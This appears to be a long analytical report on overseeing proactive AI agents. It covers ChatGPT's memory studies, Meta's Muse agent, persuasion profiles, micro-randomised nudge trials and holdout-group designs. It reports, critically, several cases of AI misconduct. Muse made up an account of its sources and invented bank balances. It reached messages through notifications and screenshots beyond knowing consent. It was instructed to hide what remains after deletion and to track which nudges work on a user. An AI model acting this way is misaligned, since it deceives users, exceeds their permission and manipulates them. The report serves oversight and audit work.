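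OpenAI evaluates ChatGPT's memory on whether it carries useful context forward, follows the user's preferences and stays up to date as time passes. All three criteria reward the system for using what it has stored. A system could score perfectly and still keep a remark the user would have wanted it to drop, so an overseer should also ask for a test of what the system leaves out.

Users can review a summary of their memories, correct it, and say which topics ChatGPT should raise and when. The last control is especially valuable for a proactive agent. However, the summary is less complete than the old list. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) reports that by September 2026 users no longer saw individual entries by default, although they could switch back to the older system. The paper adds that the entries also seemed to have disappeared from users' data exports, which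 independent researchers had relied on to find out what ChatGPT remembers.

### What researchers found in ChatGPT's memory

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examines the ChatGPT histories of 80 regular users, mostly in Europe and the United States, who requested their data under the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, and donated it. The histories of 65 users contained a total of 2,050 memory entries. The researchers searched the message just before each entry for words such as "remember" or "store". Only 84 entries, or 4%, followed such a request. ChatGPT had created the other 96% on its own.

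A keyword search misses requests that people word differently, but it would have to miss a great many to overturn the finding that most entries are automatic. Zaman and Hoque got almost the same result from a larger sample, 7,051 entries from 766 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Their search covered several languages and allowed for misspellings, and it classed 95% of entries as automatic.

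Automatic storage may not go against users' wishes. OpenAI tells users that ChatGPT may save useful details without being asked, and a proactive agent that needed a command for every fact would learn very little. The content of the stored memories is more troubling. Dash and colleagues found that 28% of entries contained personal data as the GDPR defines it. About 7% contained data in the law's specially protected categories, such as health or religion, and 35% of participants had health information in memory. OpenAI says it trains ChatGPT not to save sensitive information proactively. Yet 7% of the 2,050 entries is about 143, so even if all 84 explicit requests had concerned sensitive matters, ChatGPT would have saved about 60 sensitive entries unasked. These figures are rough, because a language model labelled the entries and agreed with human annotators only 74% of the time on a sample.

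In the same study, 52% of entries described something psychological, most often a desire or goal. One example in the paper records a fear of failure over career decisions. A proactive agent needs to know people's goals to help with them, but that knowledge would be just as useful to someone trying to sell those people something.

Most entries were accurate. A language model classified 77% as restating or paraphrasing what the user had said and another 14% as following logically from it. The remaining 9% had weak support or none, in some cases only because the language model had no access to a file the user had uploaded. In other cases, ChatGPT inferred too much. When one person asked for bands like Nirvana, ChatGPT recorded that the user likes Nirvana. That guess is harmless, but the same kind of inference could turn a question about drinking less into a record of a drinking problem.

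Memory can also make a temporary state look permanent. Zaman and Hoque describe entries such as "User experiences a persistent dry cough", which came from a question about current symptoms. They report that 41% of entries contain health content, but their classifier also gave 82% of entries its lowest risk score, which was meant only for entries with no personal health data. Their study is therefore better evidence of how entries arise than of how many concern health.

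Dash and colleagues also built a tool that rewrites a question before the user sends it. It turns "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" into a general request for strategies for quitting. More than 94% of the rewritten questions did not tie the sensitive information to the user. But the tool can only protect what she types into the chat. An agent that reads her email gets the information from messages that she and other people wrote to each other.

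### Muse's files on users and their contacts

Meta's Muse agent updates files every hour on the user and on people who appear in the chats, messages and emails it has read, according to TIME's *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (2026), which analysed the agent's internal instructions. The files record how the user met each person, what interests they share, what they have argued about, and the "tensions and alliances" within the group. Muse also analyses the day's conversations every night.

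Meta also instructs Muse to infer users' goals, including goals they "have not said out loud", and to strengthen its relationship with them by adapting how it talks and picking up inside jokes. In voice mode, Muse must never call itself an AI.

Muse also keeps track of which prompts work on the user. One of Meta's instructions includes the example entry "This user responds better to short nudges after 10 PM." The example shows what Meta wants Muse to record, but not how often Muse writes such notes or whether acting on them changes what users do.

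Some of what Muse learns leaves the user's account. Each Muse runs on its own virtual machine, a private computer in Meta's cloud, but according to its instructions, agents on many machines teach each other through "shared lessons". These lessons can include when nudges are most persuasive. Agents have to remove names and other identifying details before sharing a lesson.

A Meta spokesperson did not dispute these findings. The company says Muse remembers what matters to users, including information they choose to share about others, so that it can be helpful. Meta told TIME that it uses the de-identified lessons to improve the product and does not pass them directly between users' machines. It also says that Muse's data does not go to its advertising system, that each person decides how much access Muse gets, and that users can always tell it to forget something. Meta planned to offer encryption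 that would lock out even the company, but had not released it when TIME published its report in October. In the meantime, Meta could use people's queries to its models unless they turned this off, as Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reported at launch.

Meta deserves credit for letting users open and export Muse's files, which is how TIME could examine the instructions, but few people are likely to read them. The "forget" command doesn't necessarily erase the message in which the user shared the information, and Meta instructs Muse not to mention this: "Do not tell the user that their original messages may remain visible". A provider could have a good reason to leave a chat history intact, but hiding that from someone who has just asked for deletion is much harder to defend.

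Meta's point about what users choose to share also doesn't cover bystanders. When a user connects her inbox, she shares thousands of messages at once, and the people who wrote them have no say. Krištopaitytė (2026), in *Meta Muse AI agent raises privacy fears for non-users*, warned that Meta's 3.9 billion users could add information about their friends, family and contacts to Muse's memory. TIME put the number of Muse users at 4 million in early October. If each of their agents kept files on 20 people, there would be 80 million files, many about the same people.

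A dinner guest may be glad that the host's agent remembers a nut allergy. But the guest gains nothing from a running account of the guest's quarrels, and can't correct it or even know it exists. An overseer can allow the allergy note and forbid the account of quarrels by letting the agent remember only the facts about bystanders that a particular task requires.

### When the agent uses data the user didn't knowingly share

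In September 2026, Inc. columnist Jason Aten was chatting with his podcast co-host about the new iPhones when Muse sent him a notification. It suggested that the conversation would make a good column, offered to do the research, and flagged a message from his editor about a Monday deadline. According to TechRadar's *Meta Muse read a writer’s private messages without permission*, Aten had not asked for this help and remembered explicitly refusing Muse access to his messages.

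Meta denied that Muse had read Aten's messages without his consent. The software developer Manton Reece then tested part of the dispute, which he describes in *Muse privacy and trust* (2026). He wrote code that tried to open the Messages database on his own Mac, and the operating system blocked it because he hadn't granted his app full disk access. When he tried to get in through another program, this triggered a permission request that Aten would probably have noticed. Reece concluded that Muse almost certainly couldn't read the database without permission. He also noted that Muse had made up its first explanation, which was that it had read Aten's notifications.

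Two months later, Reuters found a route that Reece hadn't tested. Paul (2026), in *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface*, describes a Meta employee whom Muse reminded to answer her sister on Signal, an encrypted messaging service, though she hadn't knowingly given Muse access to the app. Working with staff at Signal and the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, Reuters prompted Muse to read Signal messages on test devices. On an Android phone, Muse took the text from push notifications. On a Mac, it used screenshots and Apple's accessibility tools for people with disabilities. The same requests failed on an iPhone, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘An extreme privacy violation’*.

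So an agent may be able to see messages on the screen even when the database is locked. Nobody has established which route Muse used in Aten's case. Meta replied that Muse can use other apps only through permissions that people explicitly grant, and that Mac users have to confirm screen recording and accessibility access twice (Ma, 2026, *Surprising messages from the Muse AI agent are unnerving Meta's own employees*). Meta said Android users must opt in, but one employee said he found notification access switched on by default. Employees use different versions of Muse from the public, which might explain the disagreement.

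Even if Meta is right about the permissions, a user who lets an agent see her screen to fill in a form may not realise that it can also bring up her sister's messages the next day. Overseers should therefore require separate permission for each source of information, however the agent reaches it. If she has refused access to her messages, the refusal should also cover messages that appear in notifications and screenshots.

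Some of Muse's alarming messages may have contained no real data. An employee who used it for fishing forecasts suddenly received balances for two bank accounts he had never mentioned to it. Reuters couldn't determine whether the accounts belonged to someone else or were made up. A member of Meta's Superintelligence team blamed built-in prompts that tell Muse to engage users between sessions, and said it tended to invent messages about uncomfortable topics such as money and security. Meta said that many of the messages employees had reported were invented in this way and that it had already fixed the problem. Inventing a balance would be better than leaking a customer's, but it would mean that Muse had followed an instruction to make contact when it had no real information to send, and that an agent's own account of its sources is poor evidence. Overseers need a log, kept outside the model,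 that links each message to the stored data it came from.

### Persuasion profiles

A *persuasion profile* is a record of which messages, tones or times have most influenced a particular person, such as a note that someone responds to short nudges after 10 pm. Maurits Kaptein and Dean Eckles discussed such profiles in *Selecting Effective Means to Any End* (2010). Unlike an ordinary recommendation system, which estimates what a person wants, a persuasion profile estimates what gets her to comply, such as an expert's endorsement, an option's popularity or a warning that it will soon run out. The profile works for any goal, so an agent that learns from exercise reminders that a user gives in to deadlines could use the same knowledge to sell her a subscription.

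Some evidence suggests that this kind of tailoring works. In *Adaptive Persuasive Systems* (2012), Kaptein and colleagues used a questionnaire to measure people's susceptibility to different persuasive strategies, then sent 73 of them text messages for two weeks to discourage snacking. Messages that matched a person's susceptibilities reduced snacking more than messages chosen at random or deliberately mismatched. The trial was small and short, but it resembles a proactive agent's work more closely than most later research on AI persuasion.

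### How much personal data adds to AI persuasion

Much of the fear about these profiles comes from experiments in which an AI debated people about politics. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Francesco Salvi and colleagues had 900 Americans debate either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received basic facts about the participant, such as age, education and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had these facts, participants had 81% higher odds of agreeing more with their opponent afterwards than when they debated a human without them. Without the facts, GPT-4's advantage over humans was smaller and not statistically significant.

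The 81% figure, though, compares a personalised AI with an ordinary person, so it combines the effect of personalisation with the effect of using an AI. An overseer deciding whether to restrict memory needs to know how the same AI performs with and without the user's data. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues made that comparison in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025), with nearly 77,000 people in the United Kingdom and 19 language models. Personalisation added less than one percentage point on average. Models became up to 51% more persuasive when trained to persuade, and up to 27% more persuasive when given instructions on how to argue. An earlier experiment by Hackenburg and Helen Margetts, *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (2024), found no significant difference in persuasiveness between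 GPT-4's tailored and untailored messages.

The evidence therefore suggests that banning persuasion profiles would leave most of an AI's persuasive power in place, so overseers must also look at how the provider trained and instructed the agent.

Personalisation is probably more effective over months of contact with a personal agent than it was in these experiments. The models in the experiments mostly had information about a person's demographics and opinions, while an agent can observe what she does. They had a single conversation at a fixed time, whereas an agent chooses when to make contact and can try again. The topics were political questions, on which many people already have firm views. An agent often deals with choices people care much less about, such as where to eat or which insurance to renew.

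Most importantly, an agent can experiment on one person. Suppose a user acts on 30% of messages worded one way and 40% of those worded another. To detect the difference at the usual 5% significance and 80% power, the agent would have to try each wording about 356 times. The agent in the earlier example, which sends 5.4 messages a day, would need more than four months. If the rates were 20% and 50%, it would need only about 39 tries of each, or two weeks. A ten-minute debate is too short for either test. Pooling data from thousands of users is much faster, but the results describe the average user and give each agent only a starting guess. An agent may also act on a pattern long before it has enough evidence, so its notes about what works on someone could be wrong.

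A small effect can still matter to the provider. If a profile made each message just one percentage point more likely to succeed, the same agent would sway about 20 more decisions a year for each user, who might never notice. Across 10 million users, that adds up to about 200 million decisions a year. No published experiment has measured how large the effect is after months of contact, so a provider that keeps persuasion profiles should have to measure it, using a comparison group whose agents don't keep them. A later section covers when using such a profile amounts to manipulation.

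### Setting a rule for each kind of data

Zaman and Hoque recommend letting people block memory for sensitive subjects such as health and money while keeping it for everyday preferences. For a proactive agent, an overseer also needs to control what the agent does with each memory. The provider should list every kind of data it stores, including the agent's inferences. For each kind, the overseer decides whether the agent may use it as a reason to send a message, to word a message, or for neither purpose. The agent can still use data barred from both purposes to answer the user's own questions until the retention period ends.

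The table suggests some defaults. The retention periods are judgements, and a provider could argue for others.

| Kind of data | May it trigger a message? | May it shape the wording? | How long to keep it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing instruction, such as "warn me if my bill goes up" | Yes | Yes | Until the user withdraws it |
| Everyday fact the user stated, such as being vegetarian | Yes, on related matters | Yes | One year after it was last useful |
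| Sensitive remark about health, money or relationships | Only if she asks for help with it | Only if she asks for help with it | 30 days |
| Goal the agent inferred | Not until she confirms it | Not until she confirms it | 30 days unless confirmed |
| Notes on what she responds to | No, but they may delay or cancel one | Only for length and format | 90 days |
| Fact about a bystander, such as a guest's allergy | Only for the task that needs it | Only for the task that needs it | Until the task ends |
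| Text from notifications or screens, outside a task she requested | No | No | Don't store it |

The rule for reaction notes deliberately allows some uses and not others. An agent that learns that a user ignores messages during meetings should be able to wait, so that its interruptions are less disruptive. It should not use the same notes to find the hour when she is least likely to refuse.

Now suppose that the woman with the television tells her agent one Sunday: "I drank too much at my sister's last night. I should cut down." From this remark a system could store several things:

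- She drank too much on Saturday, which is true.
- She wants to cut down, which may be a real goal or just a hangover.
- She has a drinking problem, which she never said.
- Her sister hosts parties with heavy drinking, which is a claim about a bystander.

Under these defaults, the agent may respond to the remark in that conversation. It may keep the first item for 30 days but may not bring it up. It has to ask before treating the second as a goal. It should not store the third or fourth, because the third is a diagnosis without evidence and the fourth serves no task.

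If the remark could trigger messages, a notification suggesting that she skip the wine might appear at six on Friday while a colleague is looking at her phone. Letting the remark shape the agent's wording seems gentler but can be harder to notice. The agent might leave wine off the shopping list for a dinner party without telling her, so she would have no chance to object. If she had said "help me cut down", both uses would be acceptable within limits she had agreed to. The agent should then ask when and where to contact her, and check after a month or two whether she still wants the help.

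The strict default could suppress a valuable warning, but a general warning can sometimes replace it. Suppose she later mentions a new medicine that reacts badly with alcohol. An agent that can't use the remark won't know that she drinks, but it can give everyone who mentions that medicine the same warning, as a pharmacist would. Before accepting that a sensitive memory is necessary, an overseer should check whether a general warning would be enough.

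### Testing deletion by later behaviour

Suppose she then tells the agent to forget the remark. Asking the agent whether it has done so proves little, because Muse made up an explanation for Aten and has instructions not to mention what remains after a "forget" request. Copies of the remark may remain in the original chat, a summary, an inferred goal or a note on her reactions. If the system builds its memory from past chats, a nightly update could recreate an entry she had deleted.

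An auditor can test deletion by comparing the agent's later behavior across three groups of trial accounts that differ only in how the remark is handled. In the first group, the auditor never makes the remark. In the second, the auditor makes it and then asks the agent to forget it. In the third, the auditor makes it and leaves it in memory, in a test setting that lets the agent use it freely. After several nightly updates, the auditor gives the agent the same tasks in every account, such as planning a dinner party or a free weekend, and records any messages it sends unasked.

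If deletion works, the second group's results should match the first's. But if the third group's agents also behave just like those that never received the remark, the tasks were too weak to reveal a memory, and a match between the first two groups is not evidence that deletion worked.

A common subject like alcohol will come up by chance, so the auditor should add an unusual detail, such as a rare drink that an agent would almost never mention otherwise. If the detail comes up in none of 100 accounts in the second group, the auditor can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3%. To detect subtler effects, such as wine missing from shopping lists, the auditor has to compare rates between the groups.

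This test can show that the agent still uses deleted data, but it can't confirm that the provider has erased the data, which could sit unused on a server. To confirm erasure, the auditor has to inspect the stored files and backups. Lessons that the agent has already shared with other users' agents are even harder to remove, because the provider may be unable to tell whose they were once their identifying details are removed. A provider that pools lessons should therefore get the user's permission before the agent shares anything, and keep sensitive remarks out of the pool altogether.

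## Testing whether the messages help

Users often do what an agent suggests, but they might have done it anyway. A woman who pays her internet bill an hour after a reminder may have been planning to pay it that evening. To find out what effect reminders have, a provider has to compare moments when the agent sent a message with similar moments when it didn't. The most reliable way to make the two sets similar is to decide at random whether the agent sends a message.

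### How a micro-randomised trial works

In a *micro-randomised trial*, a computer decides at random, many times for the same person, whether to send a message. Qian, Walton and colleagues, in *The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions* (2021), explain the method with HeartSteps, an app that suggests short bursts of activity to people who sit a lot. The trial had five steps:

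1. **Set the decision points.** The team first considered one every minute. Earlier data showed that people's step counts varied most around their commutes, lunch, mid-afternoon and after dinner, so the team chose five times a day and let each participant set the exact hours. Over 42 days, that made 210 decision points per person.
2. **Check availability.** HeartSteps sent nothing if the phone's sensors suggested that the person was driving, was already walking or had stopped within the past 90 seconds. Participants could also switch suggestions off for up to eight hours. The trial therefore says nothing about messages at such moments.
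3. **Choose at random.** At each available moment, the app had a 30% chance of suggesting a walk, a 30% chance of suggesting a brief movement to break up sitting, and a 40% chance of staying silent. The team had planned for about two suggestions a day but raised this to three after a pilot, because people left their phones in bags and coats and missed about one a day.
4. **Measure the proximal outcome.** This was the number of steps in the next 30 minutes. The team thought that 15 minutes would give people too little time to act, and that an hour would include too much unrelated walking.
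5. **Compare the two kinds of moment.** The researchers estimated the average difference in steps, then checked whether it changed as the weeks went by.

The quantity they estimated can be written as

$$\beta(t) = E\left[\,Y_{t+1}(1) - Y_{t+1}(0) \mid I_t = 1\,\right],$$

where $Y_{t+1}(1)$ is the number of steps that would follow a message at decision point $t$, $Y_{t+1}(0)$ is the number that would follow silence, and $I_t = 1$ means that the person is available. Nobody can observe both numbers for the same moment, but random choice makes it possible to estimate the average of each. Much of the comparison is between different moments in one person's life, so lasting differences between people, such as fitness, largely cancel out. To look for fading, researchers let the effect depend on the day $d$, for example as $\beta_0 + \beta_1 d$. A negative $\beta_1$ means that the messages are losing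 their effect.

Random choice is especially important for a proactive agent, because the agent normally chooses when to send a message. Suppose people walk after 20% of lunchtime decision points and 5% of late-evening ones, whatever the agent does. The agent sends messages at 80 of 100 lunchtime points and 20 of 100 evening ones. Walks then follow 17 of its 100 messages and 8 of the 100 times it stays silent. The messages seem to add nine percentage points, although they have no effect. Researchers can correct for this if they know the probability of a message at each decision point, by giving more weight to the rarer choices. An overseer should therefore require the agent to record that probability at every decision point, including those where it stays silent.

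A provider can adapt the method to an agent that writes its own messages. The agent decides when to send a message and writes it, and a separate program then withholds a random share of the messages, say one in five. The provider keeps the unsent text so that it can compare cases where similar messages were sent and withheld, and so that an auditor can read what the user would have received.

### A worked example

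Suppose an agent suggests short walks, and a trial covers 1,000 available moments, half with a message and half without. People walk after 60 of the 500 messages, a response rate of 12%. They walk at 45 of the 500 moments without a message, or 9%. The effect of the message is the difference of three percentage points.

Of every 100 messages, about three produce a walk that would not have happened otherwise. Nine go to people who would have walked anyway, and 88 are followed by no walk. An overseer needs to know this increase of three percentage points, although a provider could truthfully advertise a 12% response rate or say that its messages make people a third more likely to walk. Since the other 97 messages change nothing, sending messages is justified only if the benefit of one extra walk is more than about 32 times the harm of one wasted interruption.

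The three points may also be due to chance. If each moment is independent of the others, the 95% confidence interval is

$$0.03 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.12 \times 0.88}{500} + \frac{0.09 \times 0.91}{500}},$$

which runs from −0.8 to 6.8 points. The data fit a useless message, and they also fit one with twice the estimated effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of three points, the trial would need about 1,640 moments of each kind. Fifty people with five decision points a day would supply them in two weeks.

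Moments from the same person are not independent, though. The correct interval can be narrower, because comparing people with themselves removes differences between them, or wider, if the message works on only some people. For example, all 15 extra walks might come from two people. Researchers therefore use methods that account for repeated measurements of the same person, and an overseer should reject an analysis that treats 1,000 moments from ten people as if they came from 1,000 people.

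### What the trials found

Researchers have run such trials on several health apps, whose messages resemble a personal agent's reminders. *Efficacy of Contextually Tailored Suggestions for Physical Activity* (2019), by Predrag Klasnja and colleagues, gives the results for HeartSteps. In *To Prompt or Not to Prompt?* (2018), Bidargaddi, Almirall and colleagues tested messages from JOOL, a workplace wellbeing app. In *How Notifications Affect Engagement With a Behavior Change App* (2023), Bell, Garnett and colleagues tested reminders from Drink Less, an app for people in the United Kingdom who want to cut down on alcohol.

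Two more trials appeared in January 2026. Golbus, Dorsch and colleagues studied myBPmyLife, a programme for people with high blood pressure (*Impact of Push Notifications on Physical Activity and Sodium Intake*, 2026). Phillips, Bourke and colleagues texted activity suggestions to stay-at-home parents of three- and four-year-olds in the Active Family programme (*A pilot effectiveness study of a just-in-time micro-randomized controlled trial*, 2026).

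| Trial | People and length | Outcome | Average effect of a message | Change over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HeartSteps | 44 adults, 6 weeks | Steps in the next 30 minutes | 14% more, or 35 steps (p = 0.06) | Began at 66% more, then faded |
| JOOL | 1,255 users, 89 days | Self-monitoring in the app within 24 hours | 3.9% more likely | No significant change |
| Drink Less | 349 users, 30 days | Opening the app within an hour | 3.5 times as likely | No significant change |
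| myBPmyLife | 287 people, 6 months | Steps within an hour; lower-salt food choices within 24 hours | No detectable effect on either | No significant change |
| Active Family | 25 parent–child pairs, 2 weeks | Activity and sitting time in the next hour | No detectable effect on parent or child | Effect on parents' more vigorous activity grew |

In HeartSteps, a suggestion added 167 steps at the start but only 35 on average over the six weeks. If the effect declined steadily, it would have reached zero after about four weeks, and a two-week trial would have shown a gain of nearly 50% in steps. The 35-step average combines two types of message. Suggestions to walk added 59 steps on average, while suggestions to break up sitting had no detectable effect.

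The myBPmyLife result is harder to dismiss than most findings of no effect, because it rests on 187,517 decision points. The confidence interval for the change in steps runs from 2% fewer to 4% more. People took an average of 456 steps in the hour after a decision point, so the top of that range is only about 18 extra steps. Participants already walked about 7,400 steps a day and may have had little room to improve. Messages increased steps by 4% among less active participants, but this was one of several exploratory comparisons and could be due to chance.

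A finding of "no significant change" doesn't prove that messages kept working. The interval for Drink Less is consistent with the effect having halved over the month or grown by 40%. Bell and colleagues planned to recruit 1,200 people for this part of the trial, partly to detect such changes, but recruited fewer than a third of that number. The JOOL interval is also too wide to rule out that the effect disappeared before the trial ended. *Daily motivational text messages to promote physical activity*, a trial with students, found a possible gain in steps that shrank over time, as in HeartSteps.

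Active Family is the exception, since its messages seemed to work better on parents over the two weeks. But the trial tested six main outcomes and several further comparisons on 25 families, so this one result is weak evidence. Parents also got a text and a short questionnaire at every decision point, and only the suggestion that sometimes followed was randomized, so the trial did not measure the burden of the interruption itself. Most parents found the programme acceptable even though it had no detectable effect on average, so an overseer can't infer from their approval that the messages work.

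### Messages written by language models

The apps in these trials used messages that people had written in advance. A language model can write a new one for each user and occasion, and people seem to like the results. *Fine-tuning Large Language Models in Behavioral Psychology for Scalable Physical Activity Coaching* describes MHC-Coach, a model trained on a theory of the stages people go through when they change a habit. The researchers asked 632 people to compare its messages with ones written by human experts. When the messages matched the person's own stage, 68% preferred the model's. But participants only picked the message they liked better, so the result doesn't show that anyone would walk more.

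*Tailored Behavior-Change Messaging for Physical Activity* (2025) describes a trial closer to real use. For 28 days, 54 active participants received a daily motivational message, each produced by one of five methods chosen at random. One method used a language model alone, another used an algorithm that learned which type of message suited the situation, and a third combined the two. Because everyone received a message every day, the trial can compare the methods with each other but not with sending no message. *Reminder Strategies to Improve Meal-Logging Adherence*, a trial protocol, has the same limitation because its control condition is a neutral reminder.

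Two other trials include the missing comparison. *A Personalized Exercise Assistant Using Reinforcement Learning* describes a 60-day trial with four groups. One group received no messages, and the other three received messages chosen at random, by a fixed rule based on survey answers, or by an algorithm that learned during the trial. The DIAMANTE trial, which *The Impact of an Adaptive mHealth Intervention* describes, lasted six months and compared groups that got random or algorithm-chosen texts with a control group that got only a weekly request to report their mood. A provider that credits its agent's success to personalisation should have to run a similar trial, to measure how much the learning adds over random messages and how much the whole service adds over no messages.

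### The dispute over how well nudges work

An overseer who has no trial of a particular agent can use the much larger literature on nudges to judge what effect is plausible. Researchers disagree sharply about the average effect. *The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens et al., 2022) combined more than 200 studies and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations, which researchers usually call small to medium. It also found signs of publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish successes and of researchers not to submit failures.

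Maximilian Maier and colleagues replied in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (2022), which reanalysed the same data with statistical models of how publication favours positive results. The average effect dropped to 0.04, with a plausible range from 0 to 0.14. In the worked example, 9% of people walked when they got no message. By a standard conversion, an effect of 0.43 would raise that share to about 18%, while an effect of 0.04 would raise it to 9.6%.

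Any such correction depends on assumptions about unpublished studies. Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos largely avoided this problem in *RCTs to Scale* (2022) by obtaining data on every trial that two large US "nudge units" had run for government bodies. The 126 trials covered 23 million people. On average, a nudge raised the share of people who took the desired action by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in trials published in academic journals. DellaVigna and Linos attributed about 70% of the gap to selective publication, made worse by small samples, and most of the rest to differences in the nudges themselves.

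The government figure is the better starting guess for a product with millions of users. It is clearly above zero, so the title of Maier and colleagues' reply is stronger than the evidence as a whole supports. Their average covers very different interventions, and they accept that some may work. An agent's reminders are probably among the weaker interventions, since Mertens and colleagues found that changing the structure of a choice, for example by setting a default, had a larger effect than reminding people of what they already meant to do.

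Selective reporting is an even bigger danger with a provider's own tests. A provider can test dozens of message types in a week and publish only the successes. If it tests 40 useless types at the usual 5% significance level, about one will look helpful by chance. An overseer should require the provider to register each test and its main outcome before the test starts, and to report every result.

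### App use or benefit to the user

JOOL and Drink Less produced clear positive results, and both trials counted use of the app as success. The evidence on myBPmyLife shows how much that choice matters, because the verdict depends on what is measured:

- **Use of the app.** In the hour after a message about diet, people were nearly twice as likely to use the app, and they made more than twice as many searches for low-salt food. Golbus and colleagues added these measures after the trial, and the effects shrank over time without disappearing.
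- **Behaviour soon afterwards.** Messages didn't increase the number of lower-salt choices that people reported over the next day, or their steps over the next hour.
- **Behaviour after six months.** People with the whole programme, including the app and the messages, walked 489 more steps a day than a control group and consumed 285 mg less sodium.
- **Health.** The programme didn't lower systolic blood pressure compared with the control group, who monitored their own blood pressure at home.

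A provider could publish the first result alone and call its messages a success. Golbus and colleagues suggest that the messages may have helped indirectly, by bringing people back to an app whose goals and feedback changed their habits. Or the messages may have worked too slowly to show up in the short-term measures, or people may have eaten less salt without recording it. Readers can't tell from the trial which of these explanations is right, because no group had the app without the messages.

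Even as a measure of use, app opens in the first hour after a message can exaggerate its effect. In Drink Less, people opened the app in the hour after about 13% of messages and in the same hour on about 4% of evenings without one, a gain of nine percentage points. Over 24 hours, they opened it after about 35% of messages and on about 28% of evenings without one, a gain of less than seven points. So people would probably have made roughly a quarter of the extra first-hour visits later anyway.

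The trial also assigned some people to a month without notifications. Half of this group had stopped using the app by day 7, compared with day 11 among people who got a daily reminder, but this difference could easily be due to chance. Bell and colleagues couldn't say whether anyone drank less, because the drinking diaries had too many gaps and late entries. We can't tell from usage alone either. In an earlier study of 19,233 users, *Engagement With a Behavior Change App for Alcohol Reduction* (2020), half had stopped using the app within 22 days of downloading it, but some may have stopped because they had given up on cutting down and others because they had succeeded.

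Researchers in the field know about this weakness. Bidargaddi and colleagues write in their report on JOOL that evidence linking app use to better health is mostly anecdotal or correlational, and that frequent self-tracking could make stress worse. They still advise developers to use notifications to increase engagement, and some of the researchers worked for the company that makes the app. A later guide by some of the same researchers, *Designing m-Health interventions for precision mental health support* (2020), is stricter. It advises trial designers to choose a short-term outcome only if its effect on long-term health is well established.

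Wysa, a mental health chatbot that partly uses language models, messages users when they are inactive. *Evaluating and Optimizing Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions in a Digital Mental Health Intervention* (Cheng, Abraham and colleagues, 2025) sets out a series of trials of Wysa with people aged 45 or over who have chronic pain and symptoms of depression or anxiety. If a participant doesn't use the app for 24 hours, it sends her a personal message about a difficulty she has mentioned. After seven days, it tells her that it will pause notifications, waits three days, sends a suggestion and then goes back to its earlier schedule. The trials measure short-term success by whether she uses the app.

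There is a reasonable case for this, since Wysa delivers its therapy through the app and people can't benefit from exercises they never open. The trials also measure depression and anxiety, include a control group that never gets the new messages, and test rules that cut notifications to suit a person's habits. But a user may have stopped using the app because she feels better, and a message about her old difficulty would count as a success if she opened it. If the messages increase use without improving symptoms, they should count as a failure.

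App use is an even worse measure for a general-purpose agent, which people use to save effort. If the agent gets a refund for the woman with the television and she never has to open the app, it has done its job. For each type of message, a provider should choose an outcome that the user would recognise as a benefit. For a price alert, it could be the money she has saved a month later, minus what she spent on anything the message led her to buy. For a warning about a scheduling conflict, it could be whether the conflict still existed on the day. When the aim is to make someone feel better, researchers can ask them how they feel, as in *Personalizing digital mental health*, where participants rated their mood three hours after receiving a therapy-based text or no message.

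### What short trials miss

**Habituation.** Frequent messages can lose their effect even when they aren't false alarms, so Qian and colleagues recommend sending no more than are needed for the desired effect. A trial of a few weeks can detect the start of this decline, as HeartSteps did, but can't show where it ends.

Someone who walks after a message may compensate by walking less later in the day. Qian and colleagues give this as one reason a message can achieve its short-term aim without any long-term gain. Measuring outcomes over a longer period helps detect this, but the effects of different messages then begin to overlap. Golbus and colleagues had to leave 22.6% of decision points out of their analysis of food choices over 24 hours because of this overlap.

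A micro-randomised trial can overstate how much an agent's messages help if users have come to depend on them, because it compares moments with and without a message among people who all have the agent. Suppose a user paid 80% of her bills on time before she had an agent. After a year of reminders she has stopped checking for herself, and she now pays 85% on time with a reminder and 50% without one. The trial would show that a reminder adds 35 percentage points, but with reminders she is only five points better off than if she had never had the agent. The trial's estimate rises as the agent weakens her own habit, because she pays fewer bills on time without a reminder.

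**Lost skill.** An agent that handles someone's planning or difficult messages could plausibly make them worse at doing these things themselves. Direct evidence from personal agents is lacking, but a study of doctors gives some reason for concern. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) followed four Polish clinics that introduced software to flag possible growths during examinations. When experienced doctors then worked without the software, they found precancerous growths in 22.4% of patients, down from 28.4% before the clinics introduced it. This was not a randomised trial, so another change in those months may explain the drop.

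**Effects on other people.** An agent may make its user more punctual by sending her colleagues more requests. Active Family is unusual in measuring a second person, since the children wore activity monitors too. Trials of personal agents should also measure effects on the people the agent is most likely to burden, such as volunteers whose shifts it offers to rearrange.

*Advancing Behavioral Intervention and Theory Development for Mobile Health* sets out a year-long successor to HeartSteps, which is long enough to track any fading in the messages' effects. All its participants have the app, however, so it can't show how their year would have gone without it. *Distal Causal Excursion Effects* (2025) offers a way to estimate how messages in a micro-randomised trial affect an outcome measured much later. This helps decide which messages to keep, but it still only compares different ways of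 messaging people who have the agent.

### A long-running holdout group

To measure the overall effect of an agent's unrequested messages, a provider needs a *holdout group*, a set of randomly chosen users who receive none. These users should have the same agent as everyone else, with the same memory and tools, except that it never messages them first. If the comparison group had no agent at all, the result would also include the value of having an assistant that answers questions.

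The design has four parts:

1. Among users who agree to take part, the provider randomly assigns a small share to the silent version for at least a year.
2. The others get the ordinary agent, which holds back a random share of its messages. This is a micro-randomised trial inside the larger one, and it shows which types of message work and whether they are fading.
3. The provider compares the two groups on outcomes it named in advance, such as late fees, missed appointments, hours spent on the phone, and whether users achieved goals they set at the start. It counts everyone in the group they were assigned to, including people who switch the agent off. Otherwise an agent that drives away the people it annoys would look better for it.
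4. At the end, the provider silences the agent for a random half of its long-term users for several weeks. If they now manage their bills worse than the holdout group, which never had reminders, the agent has probably made them dependent.

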